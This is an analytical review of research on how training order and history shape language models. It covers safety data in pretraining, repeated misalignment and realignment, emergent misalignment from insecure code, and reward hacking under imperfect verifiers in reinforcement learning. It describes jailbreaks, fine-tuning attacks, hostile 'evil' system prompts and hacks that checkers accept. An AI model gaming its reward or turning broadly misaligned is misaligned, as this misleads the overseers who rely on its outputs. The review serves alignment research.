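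With ordinary sampling of answers, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model that never saw harmful subjects was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, starting at around 20% worked best. The researchers also used the harmful-text tag to steer the output, discarding any draft that the model was likely to follow with the tag. Models that had seen the tag from the beginning then did best, perhaps because they had had the most time to learn what it meant. But under the same steering, models that started at 20% or 60% were much harder to jailbreak with optimized strings of text.

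The first three models trained on the same kind of data from the 60% mark onwards, so differences between them must come from earlier in training. Those differences could still be due to the amount of safety data rather than its timing, because models that started on it earlier saw more of it in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter as well. This inference is reasonable, but their error bars come from repeatedly sampling the same models, and repeating pretraining might change the order of models with similar results.

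The content of safety data may matter more than when it is introduced. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into short segments and inserted a verdict after each one on whether it was safe. The text ended after an unsafe verdict, so that models would learn to stop. To compare this method with others, they built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which it was safe to ask what a drug does but unsafe to ask which drug would cause a particular harm.

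They pretrained small models on descriptions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. Removing the harmful statements from pretraining still left a jailbreak success rate of 43.2%. A model trained on the fact that a drug causes heart failure can evidently infer which drug to name when asked how to cause heart failure. The success rate was 62.0% when the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings and 2.2% with the safety verdicts. Removing every mention of a harmful effect also brought the rate close to zero, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The model with safety verdicts scored 75% on those questions.

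A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, also resisted attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, better when trained with the verdicts. This shows that behaviour learned in pretraining can withstand later training. But Li and colleagues also put the verdicts into the fine-tuning data that taught the models to refuse, so the improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone. They also didn't test verdicts introduced late in pretraining.

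### Primacy bias and model size

Early data can also affect how well a model learns what comes next. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use "primacy bias" in this narrower sense, for the harm that early data do to later learning. They compare two models with $N$ weights. One trains on the target data from the start, and the other trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, made up mostly of target data, without any reset. Primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains:

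$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\left[\ell\big(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta_{\text{target first}}(t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss or error on the target data and $t$ is the number of training steps. If the final objective alone determined the outcome, the gap would be zero.

In one experiment, small image classifiers trained for 30,000 steps on real pictures with random labels, then for 120,000 steps on the target task. Narrow networks ended up clearly less accurate than networks of the same size that had started on the target, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. Narrow networks also reused more of the neurons that had been most active on the early data, while wide networks seem to have had enough spare neurons to learn the target separately. The early phase affected later learning even though the networks had lost most of their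 accuracy on the random labels by the end.

However, every fourth step of the second phase used a new set of randomly labelled pictures instead of target data, which kept pulling the network back towards the early task. Part of the gap in narrow networks may therefore come from training on two tasks at once after a bad start. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the second phase had no randomly labelled pictures.

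Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, using more data for the larger models. The first half of training used either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three quarters English for every model. At all three sizes, models that began on one of the alternatives ended with a higher English loss than models that began on English. The researchers conclude that size protects a model from this effect only if the model has more capacity than its data requires.

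This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the classifiers. The English-first models spent 87.5% of their training on English and the others 37.5%, so the training data differed in content as well as order. The runs were also very short. The largest model saw about 1.4 billion bytes of text, which is less than one token per weight, while a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. Harwani and Zheng judged this largely enough for the models to converge, but some of the gap might close with longer training.

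A wide network can learn the target perfectly and still keep traces of earlier data in directions that the target doesn't constrain, as the two-weight model did. The gap measures only how well a model does on the target, so the result for wide networks doesn't prove that large models forget their early training. Because all these results are about loss and accuracy, they don't show whether an early disposition would survive.

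Including a small amount of the later data early in training reduced the damage. When Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of training steps with examples from the later English data, the models learned English better and had a lower loss across both kinds of data. Two other studies also support early exposure. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed post-training data into the pretraining of models with 135 million weights, and the models retained more of what they learned from that data after further fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises developers to add specialized data as early in training as possible. Both studies measured loss, and adding data early also means that the model sees it more often.

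### Curricula and the learning rate

Results on curricula for pretraining are mixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order of the same documents with three others, each based on one measure: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. Training went through the same broad phases in every order, and the curriculum mainly changed which documents the model saw in each phase. This agrees with the small differences between orderings in the previous section.

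Order has a larger effect when the early data are unlike anything that follows. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models on artificial sequences about a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The models had to work out what was left on the stack after several additions and removals. This warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the language training that followed.

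The warm-up hardly changed the models' loss on ordinary text, but after fine-tuning, the smaller model scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The benefit was much smaller when the researchers mixed the same sequences into the language data, and it vanished when they put the sequences after the language data. A similar task with a queue, where the first item in is the first out, didn't help. Models with similar loss therefore differed in ability depending on when they saw the sequences.

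Such warm-ups aren't reliable, however. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) lists many runs in several languages in which a warm-up on formal languages made the model worse by as much as 10.9%. Shinnick and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three pretraining seeds, so their result is more credible than one from a single run. They measured reasoning ability and did not test dispositions.

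The learning rate can also make a curriculum seem useless. Developers usually want the best data near the end, where later training won't overwrite what the model learned from it. But the learning rate is lowest then, so each example changes the weights less. These two effects can cancel out, so an experiment may find that order makes no difference even though it does.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of selected, high-quality data in the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant and lowers it only at the end. The two schedules gave similar results on ordinary data. With the better data at the end, the warmup-stable-decay run had the best score of all, but the cosine run did slightly worse than the cosine run on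 ordinary data.

The developers conjecture that the cosine schedule had made the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. A rough calculation supports this. Both schedules lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. Over the last tenth of training, a cosine schedule averages about 11% of its peak rate. If the other schedule lowers the rate linearly over the same period, it averages 55%, so the late data could move the weights about five times as far.

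*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to find the best point in training to place high-quality data. It measures the finished model's loss on the data from each point in its training. The data with the lowest loss affected the model most. When the learning rate drops in steps, this lowest point can come well before the end of training, and placing high-quality data there gave the best results. Its position depends on a timescale set partly by the learning rate and weight decay, which similarly affect how fast a difference between two runs fades.

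The learning rate may also help explain why the two main experiments on values got different results. Minder and colleagues added the late comments while the learning rate was falling, and the early comments worked better. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again for midtraining and for the extra training at the end, and late documents then worked nearly as well as ten times as many documents spread throughout training. Some of the apparent benefit of teaching values early could therefore come from larger training steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the late comments were enough to make Minder's models resist jailbreaks. Repeating Minder's experiment with the same learning rate for early and late comments would show how much of the 19-point gap is due to timing alone.

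## What successive rounds of fine-tuning leave behind

When a second round of fine-tuning reverses a behaviour, it usually leaves traces of the first round. The behaviour can go back to its starting level, yet the model relearns it faster afterwards and still gives the old training text an unusually high probability. This is good evidence that hidden traces remain, but weaker evidence that they involve values, because much of what the models retained may be the style of the old answers.

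### Forward, back and forward again

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested in three stages whether later training erases the effects of earlier training. They first trained a language model towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers to dangerous requests. Then they trained it on opposite answers until the behaviour returned to its starting level. Finally, they trained it on the first stage's data again. If the second stage had erased the effects of the first, the length of the first stage would make no difference to the third.

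The researchers used three models with two to eight billion weights, after some ordinary instruction training. They ran the experiment with safe answers, bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. To find score-matched checkpoints, they tested the model every 128 steps during the second stage, then at every step near the point where its score reached the starting level. The matched scores were within half a percentage point of the starting score for safety and sentiment. For misalignment they were within three points, because that test had only 44 prompts.

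The behaviour quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had been. In the third stage, models with a longer first stage relearned faster in every version of the experiment, and bad behaviour came back as readily as good. A model that seemed to have been repaired by training on good advice became broadly misaligned again after a few steps of training on bad advice. Plantinga and colleagues call this kind of faster relearning a savings effect, and used it to detect the forgotten languages in their speech models.

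Matching test scores therefore don't prove that the effects of earlier training are gone. The experiment is less useful for judging where training finally ends. Models with a long first stage had trained on more of the relevant examples overall, so the all-data view also predicts that they would relearn faster. In the third stage, all the models were also moving towards the same behaviour, at different speeds. Huang and colleagues used no weight decay, so their training had nothing to gradually remove old differences.

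### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a formula for how one small training step changes the alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. It is simplest for a model whose whole answer is a single token. Let $a_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ among the model's aligned answers, $b_i$ its probability among the non-aligned ones, and $p_i$ its frequency in the new training data. The formula also needs a kernel, a table of how much training on one answer affects each of the others. With an identity kernel, training on an answer directly affects only that answer's own score, and

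$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,(a_i-b_i)}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force measures how much more the new data resemble the model's aligned answers than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's present answers and how narrow they are. Narrowness is measured by the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, which is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

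Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and its non-aligned answers are so varied that the sum of their squared probabilities is almost zero. The rebound force is −0.9 if every aligned answer is the same sentence and −0.09 if the aligned answers are spread evenly over ten sentences. New data that favour neither kind of answer would lower the score ten times as fast in the first case.

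The rebound term doesn't refer to the model's original state, although its name suggests that the model keeps a record of it. The force exists because gradient descent raises the probability of answers in the new data at the expense of the answers the model gives now. If the new data had exactly the same distribution as the model's own answers, the two forces would cancel and $S$ wouldn't change.

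Training history has its effect through $a_i$ and $b_i$. For example, two models might both refuse 30% of dangerous requests and then be trained on safety data that always use the same refusal sentence. The first model already uses that sentence in 60% of its refusals and the second in 10%, while all their other answers are spread thinly over many wordings. The bracket is then about $0.6 - 0.3\times0.36 = 0.49$ for the first model and $0.1 - 0.3\times0.01 = 0.10$ for the second. Despite having the same score, the first model initially relearns to refuse about five times as fast. Huang and colleagues compare this leftover from earlier training to the weight directions that a new task leaves alone in a linear model, as in the two-weight example.

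Real models don't have an identity kernel. The full theorem allows any kernel but assumes that it stays fairly stable, so the theorem applies only to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure either force in a real language model, so they present their experiments only as consistent with the theory.

They tested the prediction about narrowness with four sets of refusals for the same dangerous requests: one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary written answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores and then lost their safety faster, even when the second stage contained only ordinary instructions. The result with ordinary instructions is the best evidence for a rebound force, because the second stage of the main experiment trained directly against the behaviour, and any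 theory would predict a reversal there. But the two narrowest sets had one-sentence answers, which were probably much shorter than the others, so the difference may reflect length as well as narrowness.

### What the likelihoods show

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the score-matched checkpoints still favoured the first stage's data. The table gives the log-probability per token that the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, assigned to those data, averaged here over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean the model assigned the text a higher probability.

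| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Bad advice | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.380 | −2.326 | −2.990 | −3.037 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.164 | −2.882 | −2.919 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.188 | −2.875 | −2.914 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.100 | −2.869 | −2.909 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.143 | −2.863 | −2.902 |

The likelihood of the safe answers never went back to the base model's level. After the longest first stage, each token of those answers was about 40% more probable than under the base model, even though the two models gave safe answers equally often.

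Part of that gap probably comes from the second stage, which the base model also skipped. For the film reviews, the second stage was more film reviews, and training on negative reviews will make positive ones more probable too, since they share a subject and a style. A model trained only on the second stage would have been a better control. Comparing the lower rows with each other avoids most of this problem. Between 128 and 1,024 steps, the probability per token rose by about 11% for safe answers but only 2% for reviews, and it did not rise steadily for bad advice. The first stage seems to leave a trace that grows with its length, but outside the safety data that trace is small or noisy.

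### Elasticity

Another explanation for the reversal is that fine-tuned models are drawn back towards what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. A pretrained model resists moving away from its original behaviour, and after alignment training it moves back towards that behaviour when further training disturbs it.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Take a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller amount $l$ of new data. If $\gamma$ measures how badly the model compresses each of the first two datasets, then up to a constant factor,

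$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} \;\sim\; \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}$$

If there is a thousand times more pretraining text than alignment data, further fine-tuning makes the model get worse at the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as at the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft spring much further.

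"Language Models Resist Alignment" reports elasticity in models of several types and sizes. During further fine-tuning, performance fell quickly until the model was close to its pretraining behaviour, and then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

The elasticity theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. Its result depends on the sizes of the datasets but not their order, so pretraining dominates because its dataset is larger, whether or not it came first. Elasticity is therefore a version of the all-data view, although it sounds like a theory of history.

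Elasticity can explain why safety training fades while a model's general command of language survives. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why a longer first stage leaves a larger trace at score-matched checkpoints. The theorem explains this better, since a model fitted to all its data would keep something from the first stage, and more from a longer one. But the theorem doesn't explain why the behaviour returns all the way to its starting level while the likelihood doesn't.

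Ji and colleagues say that more deeply aligned models return to their pretrained behaviour faster, but Huang and colleagues found a quick return regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. In the alignment-pretraining experiments, Tice and colleagues saw no drift back towards pretraining when they continued training on code and multiple-choice questions. The drift may therefore depend on the new data as well as on the sizes of the old datasets.

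### How answer length can look like memory

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary difference between two datasets can be mistaken for an effect of training history. They fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also tried the order good, bad, good. Each round used the same 6,000 questions, and only the answers changed. To measure misalignment, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions and had another model grade its answers.

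At first the results looked like strong path dependence. Fine-tuning on bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 examples of good advice reversed most of this. A second round of bad advice then had little effect, so the recovered model seemed more resistant to it than the original chat model had been.

The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the recovered model again, so the apparent protection had come from the difference in length. They saw similar trends with medical advice. According to the paper's summary, rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but this is less clear from the detailed results, which still describe the model realigning quickly after the lengths were matched. The study doesn't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to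 learn from, so each round of good advice may have trained the model more than each round of bad advice.

The same flaw could affect Huang and colleagues' safety experiment. Another language model wrote their safe answers, while the unsafe ones came from a public dataset, so the two sets differed in style and probably in length. This makes it harder to tell what the models relearned, because a model that had kept only the style of the safe answers would also relearn them faster. The difference can't easily explain why a longer first stage led to faster relearning, since every model in that comparison was trained on the same two sets.

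This objection applies less to the film reviews, because the positive and negative ones came from the same collection. Models relearned faster there too, so style differences between the datasets are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But writing positive reviews is only weakly a disposition. The bad advice is closer to what matters for alignment, but Huang and colleagues don't describe matching the lengths of the good and bad answers. Repeating their three stages with answers of the same length and style would be a much better test of whether a value leaves a trace.

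Rao and colleagues also looked for traces in the weights. Earlier work had linked emergent misalignment to a sudden change in the direction the weights moved during fine-tuning. They saw such a change at about step 200 of the first round of bad advice, but it didn't match the rise in misalignment and didn't recur in later rounds. The direction did swing more widely from round to round, which might be a trace of the earlier rounds, but this happened whether the model was getting better or worse.

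### Repeated rounds

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested a longer sequence, putting Llama 3.1, an open language model, through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. In one version, it used the same pairs of answers in both directions and only swapped which answer counted as preferred. Each misalignment left the model slightly less unsafe than the previous misalignment had, and each realignment left it slightly more unsafe than the previous realignment had, until the scores settled. This suggests that alternating training doesn't simply move a model back and forth between two states.

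The same training therefore had a smaller effect each time, so the result depended on the earlier rounds. The cause could be a declining ability to learn rather than a memory of values, since the model's general usefulness also declined modestly over the five rounds. A second set of preference data realigned the model poorly. It lowered the unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but after that the score stayed close to 0.77 whichever direction the researchers trained in.

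A model's answers about itself can also fail to reveal the lasting effects of earlier fine-tuning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned to be misaligned and then realigned. The models' answers about their own intentions and harmfulness mostly followed the changes in their behaviour. In the two smaller models, however, those answers improved after realignment while the behaviour remained more harmful. The smallest model, when trained on insecure code, scored as more harmful after realignment than before.

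### Misalignment that arrives late

A disposition can also change within a single round of fine-tuning, after the model has apparently learned its task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on code with security flaws. They trained a second copy of each on secure code to subtract the general effect of fine-tuning. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception and power, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

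Only two of the 12 models became more misaligned than their secure counterparts with both seeds tested, and three more did so with one seed. The division between these groups depends partly on the statistical cutoff of 0.05, since the Llama model with 70 billion weights missed it on one seed with a p-value of 0.051. The table lists every run in which misalignment appeared. "Last safe step" is the last checkpoint, out of 40 steps, at which the difference was not statistically significant.

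| Model | Seed | Drop in alignment score at the end | Last safe step | Narrow task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

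On average, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task before misalignment appeared. The seed affected both when misalignment appeared and how strong it was, as the two Qwen3-235B runs show. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the alignment score fell by three or four points while the score on the narrow task was already near its limit. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore do equally well on the narrow task but have very different dispositions.

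Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't establish that the disposition changed at constant loss. They measured how often a model wrote insecure code, and the training loss can keep falling after that rate has levelled off. A model that already writes a flawed program every time can still make the exact programs in the training data more probable. A continued fall in loss would be consistent with Turner and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the general solution fits the data slightly better than the narrow one. On this account, training reaches a narrow solution first and then drifts towards the general one.

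Misalignment doesn't always appear late either. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. In the models where they could find a safe checkpoint, misalignment appeared after an average of only 39% of the total fall in loss. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm, so learning the task and becoming misaligned may have been nearly the same change. This also helps reconcile their results with those of Turner and colleagues, who found strong misalignment from bad medical advice in much smaller models.

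The learning rate mattered as well. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same insecure code with the learning rate cut to 3% of the default. The model kept about 98% of its performance on the task, and 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. The objective and the data were unchanged, so the result clearly depended on the training setup. But the weights probably also moved less overall, in which case a low learning rate is another way of stopping early.

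Stopping early doesn't always prevent the change. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models hostile system prompts, such as one telling the model to be evil. With these prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and much more often than the version trained on secure code (21% to 27%). So in this model, the misalignment was already present before it showed in answers to ordinary questions. But with the "evil" prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%. Much of its remaining susceptibility to the prompt could come from fine-tuning in general.

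### A record of training order

The clearest evidence that a model can retain the order of its training comes from experiments on factual knowledge. In its six-stage experiment, *Fresh in memory* gave invented names to 16,000 famous people, divided them into six groups and trained a small language model on each group in turn. A linear probe could then tell first-group names from last-group names with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. When the model trained on an earlier group again at the end, that group's names moved to the most recent position in the model's activations. The model therefore seems to record how recently it trained on something, although the amount of training also affects this record.

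Next, they mixed all six groups together and trained on the mixture for another 30 passes. A good order swap requires an identical last stage, and this comes close because nothing in the mixture separates early names from late ones. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed almost level. The researchers suggest that the distinction remained because it didn't interfere with the task, so nothing in the training pushed gradient descent to remove it. They had also switched off weight decay, which might have removed it slowly.

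The researchers tested whether simpler differences, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence in its answers, could explain the record. Balancing these between early and late names usually made little difference to the probe. The record was much weaker for individual training questions than for names. When every name appeared in both stages with different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal.

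After extra fine-tuning, the model could state with about 80% accuracy which of two training stages a new name came from. Nobody has shown that models use this information without such fine-tuning. If they could use it, they might recognize beliefs or habits that developers had added recently and treat them differently from older ones. The experiment involved names and facts, not dispositions.

### Curvature and the loss of safety training

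Safety behaviour can be much less durable than such a record, and it can weaken even when the new data have nothing to do with safety. This is surprising at first sight, because experiments suggest that safety depends on a small part of a model. If a model has $n$ weights and safety is sensitive to changes in $d$ directions, a random change to the weights has only about $d/n$ of its squared length along those directions. With a thousand sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a million.

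Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into the sensitive directions anyway. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

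The first term may be harmless, with $g$ at right angles to every sensitive direction. But $Hg$ usually points in a different direction from $g$, and it can have a component along the sensitive ones. Movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$. Because the original model sits at the best point for safety, the damage grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse.

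The theorem holds only early in training and only if the curvature steers training towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these conditions, but they didn't show that the conditions generally hold. They confirmed that safety depends mostly on a few directions in the models they examined, but they didn't measure the steering because it would have taken too much computation.

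Their main experiment tested a simpler idea. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more damage to safety, including the bad financial and medical advice. One set of ordinary instructions, chosen because it was known to weaken safety, was an exception. When they trained adapters instead, they found no clear relationship between overlap and damage. The researchers calculated the overlap from the finished weight change, so the result shows that harmful training moves a model in the sensitive directions, but it doesn't show that curvature causes that movement.

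If safety does depend on a few sharp directions, a small movement along them could remove the safe behaviour while leaving most of what the model had learned in place, and a small movement back could restore it. This would explain why the behaviour is lost and regained so quickly, though no experiment has yet connected these fast reversals to sharp directions.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split between fast and slow changes in a model trained on an artificial language with four levels of rules. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the rules at a single level and continued training. The model's loss fairly quickly reached that of a model that could use only the levels below the change. Learning the new rules took far longer, especially when the change was near the bottom, because the model also had to relearn every level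 above it. The measurements cover only loss, but they show why a quick change in output needn't mean that training has rebuilt the structure underneath.

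## Training on data the model generates itself

In the fine-tuning experiments discussed so far, developers chose the training examples in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so its current behaviour determines what it trains on next. An accident early in training can therefore persist by affecting later training data, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

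### Where the examples come from

A supervised step and the simplest kind of reinforcement learning step look almost the same:

$$\text{supervised:}\quad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y), \qquad y \text{ from the dataset}$$

$$\text{reinforcement:}\quad \Delta\theta = \eta\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y), \qquad y \text{ from the model}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer. Researchers call the model's answer probabilities its policy. Supervised training draws answers from a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning samples them from the current policy, so each update changes how often each answer appears in the next one.

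If the checker doesn't change, the average reward is still a fixed function of the weights, as proponents of the landscape view can point out. But each update is computed only from answers the model produces, so an answer it never produces has no effect on the update, even if it would earn the highest reward.

In 2022, a commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. The commenter thought it would arise by default in reinforcement learning and in active learning, where a model influences which examples it gets labels for, but not in ordinary pretraining on fixed text. The commenter gave no experimental evidence. Another commenter noted that in almost any reinforcement learning paper, runs with different seeds often give quite different results.

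### Two equally good actions

Suppose a model chooses between two actions that both earn a reward of 1. A single number $z$, called a logit, sets the probability $p$ of the first action:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With a step size of 1, drawing the first action raises $z$ by $1-p$, and drawing the second lowers it by $p$. Training starts at $z = 0$, where $p$ is 0.50. If the model happens to draw the first action twice in a row, $p$ rises to 0.62 and then to 0.71, although neither action is better.

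The expected change in $z$ is zero, because the first action comes up with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$:

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)\,p = 0$$

The variance of the change is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a lopsided policy changes slowly. Because the expected change is always zero, a run that gets ahead in $z$ by luck keeps its lead on average, however long training continues.

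By contrast, in supervised training on a dataset that contains the two actions equally often, the expected change in $z$ is $0.5 - p$, which moves $p$ back towards 0.5. Starting from 0.71, ten average updates bring $p$ down to 0.51. With fixed data, the effect of a chance event can last only in aspects of the model that the data don't constrain, whereas in reinforcement learning it can last even in the behaviour that training rewards.

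The result depends on the algorithm, however. Many methods subtract a baseline from the reward before each update. With a baseline of 1, both actions in the example count as 0, and $p$ stays at 0.50. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the experiments below use, subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, they provide no training signal.

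### When some answers fail

A baseline doesn't remove another effect, which appears once some answers earn less than others. Give three answers a logit each, and let A and B earn 1 while C earns 0. The average change in the logit of answer $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If the probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C, then $\bar r$ is 0.5. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.20 and B's by 0.05. A pulls further ahead of B only because the model already tries it more often. If training continues indefinitely in small steps, A ends up with all the probability, and B would have done so if the two had started the other way round. Chance can thus give one answer a small lead, which the gradient then enlarges.

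The effect becomes a safety problem when one of the rewarded answers is wrong. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the available tests and fails on everything else. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. They call the accepted incorrect answers hacks and write $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Under exact gradient training, this share grows if and only if

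$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so a larger share of hacks favours a further increase. In the three-answer example, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks spread only if they make up more than half of the accepted answers. In a language model, the same weights affect many answers, so the first term can be positive, and hacks can then spread from a small share. The condition describes a single moment in training and can stop holding later.

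Wheaton's argument against deception assumes that training corrects a model's mistakes because they lower its reward, but a mistake that the checker accepts raises the reward.

### Equal accuracy before the same next stage

When models generate their own training data, two models with the same score could still learn different things from the same reinforcement learning. The evidence for this concerns capability, mostly in mathematics, rather than dispositions. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared small student models in two ways. Some were trained on correct solutions written by a larger teacher (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Others wrote their own solutions, and the teacher scored every token (on-policy distillation, or OPD). All were then trained with the same reinforcement learning with verifiable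 rewards (RLVR), which rewards solutions that pass an automatic check, such as matching a known answer. The table gives final accuracy in percent over seven tests, and each range covers several checkpoints from the preparatory stage.

| Student | SFT, then RLVR | OPD, then RLVR | Accuracy before RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4–36.8 | 38.5–43.1 | Similar, SFT slightly ahead |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1–25.7 | 26.7–27.5 | OPD ahead |
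| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7–19.6 | 20.1–21.5 | OPD ahead |

Only the first row compares models with similar starting accuracy. In that comparison, every OPD model finished above every SFT model after 260 identical training steps. Entropy, which measures how varied a model's answers are, overlapped between the groups and didn't explain the result. The models therefore had similar scores but still differed because of their earlier training, though the difference affected how well they learned mathematics. The ranges don't include variation across random seeds, and the OPD models were still improving at the end, so the experiment doesn't show where either group would level off.

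Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that the order of post-training stages matters. Their Qwen3-4B student scored at least 38.5% when OPD was followed by RLVR. With RLVR first, it reached 38.5% and then fell to 28.4% during OPD with the same teacher. The effect of order is large, but the two sequences end on different objectives. The comparison in the table is better evidence that training history matters, because the last stage is the same.

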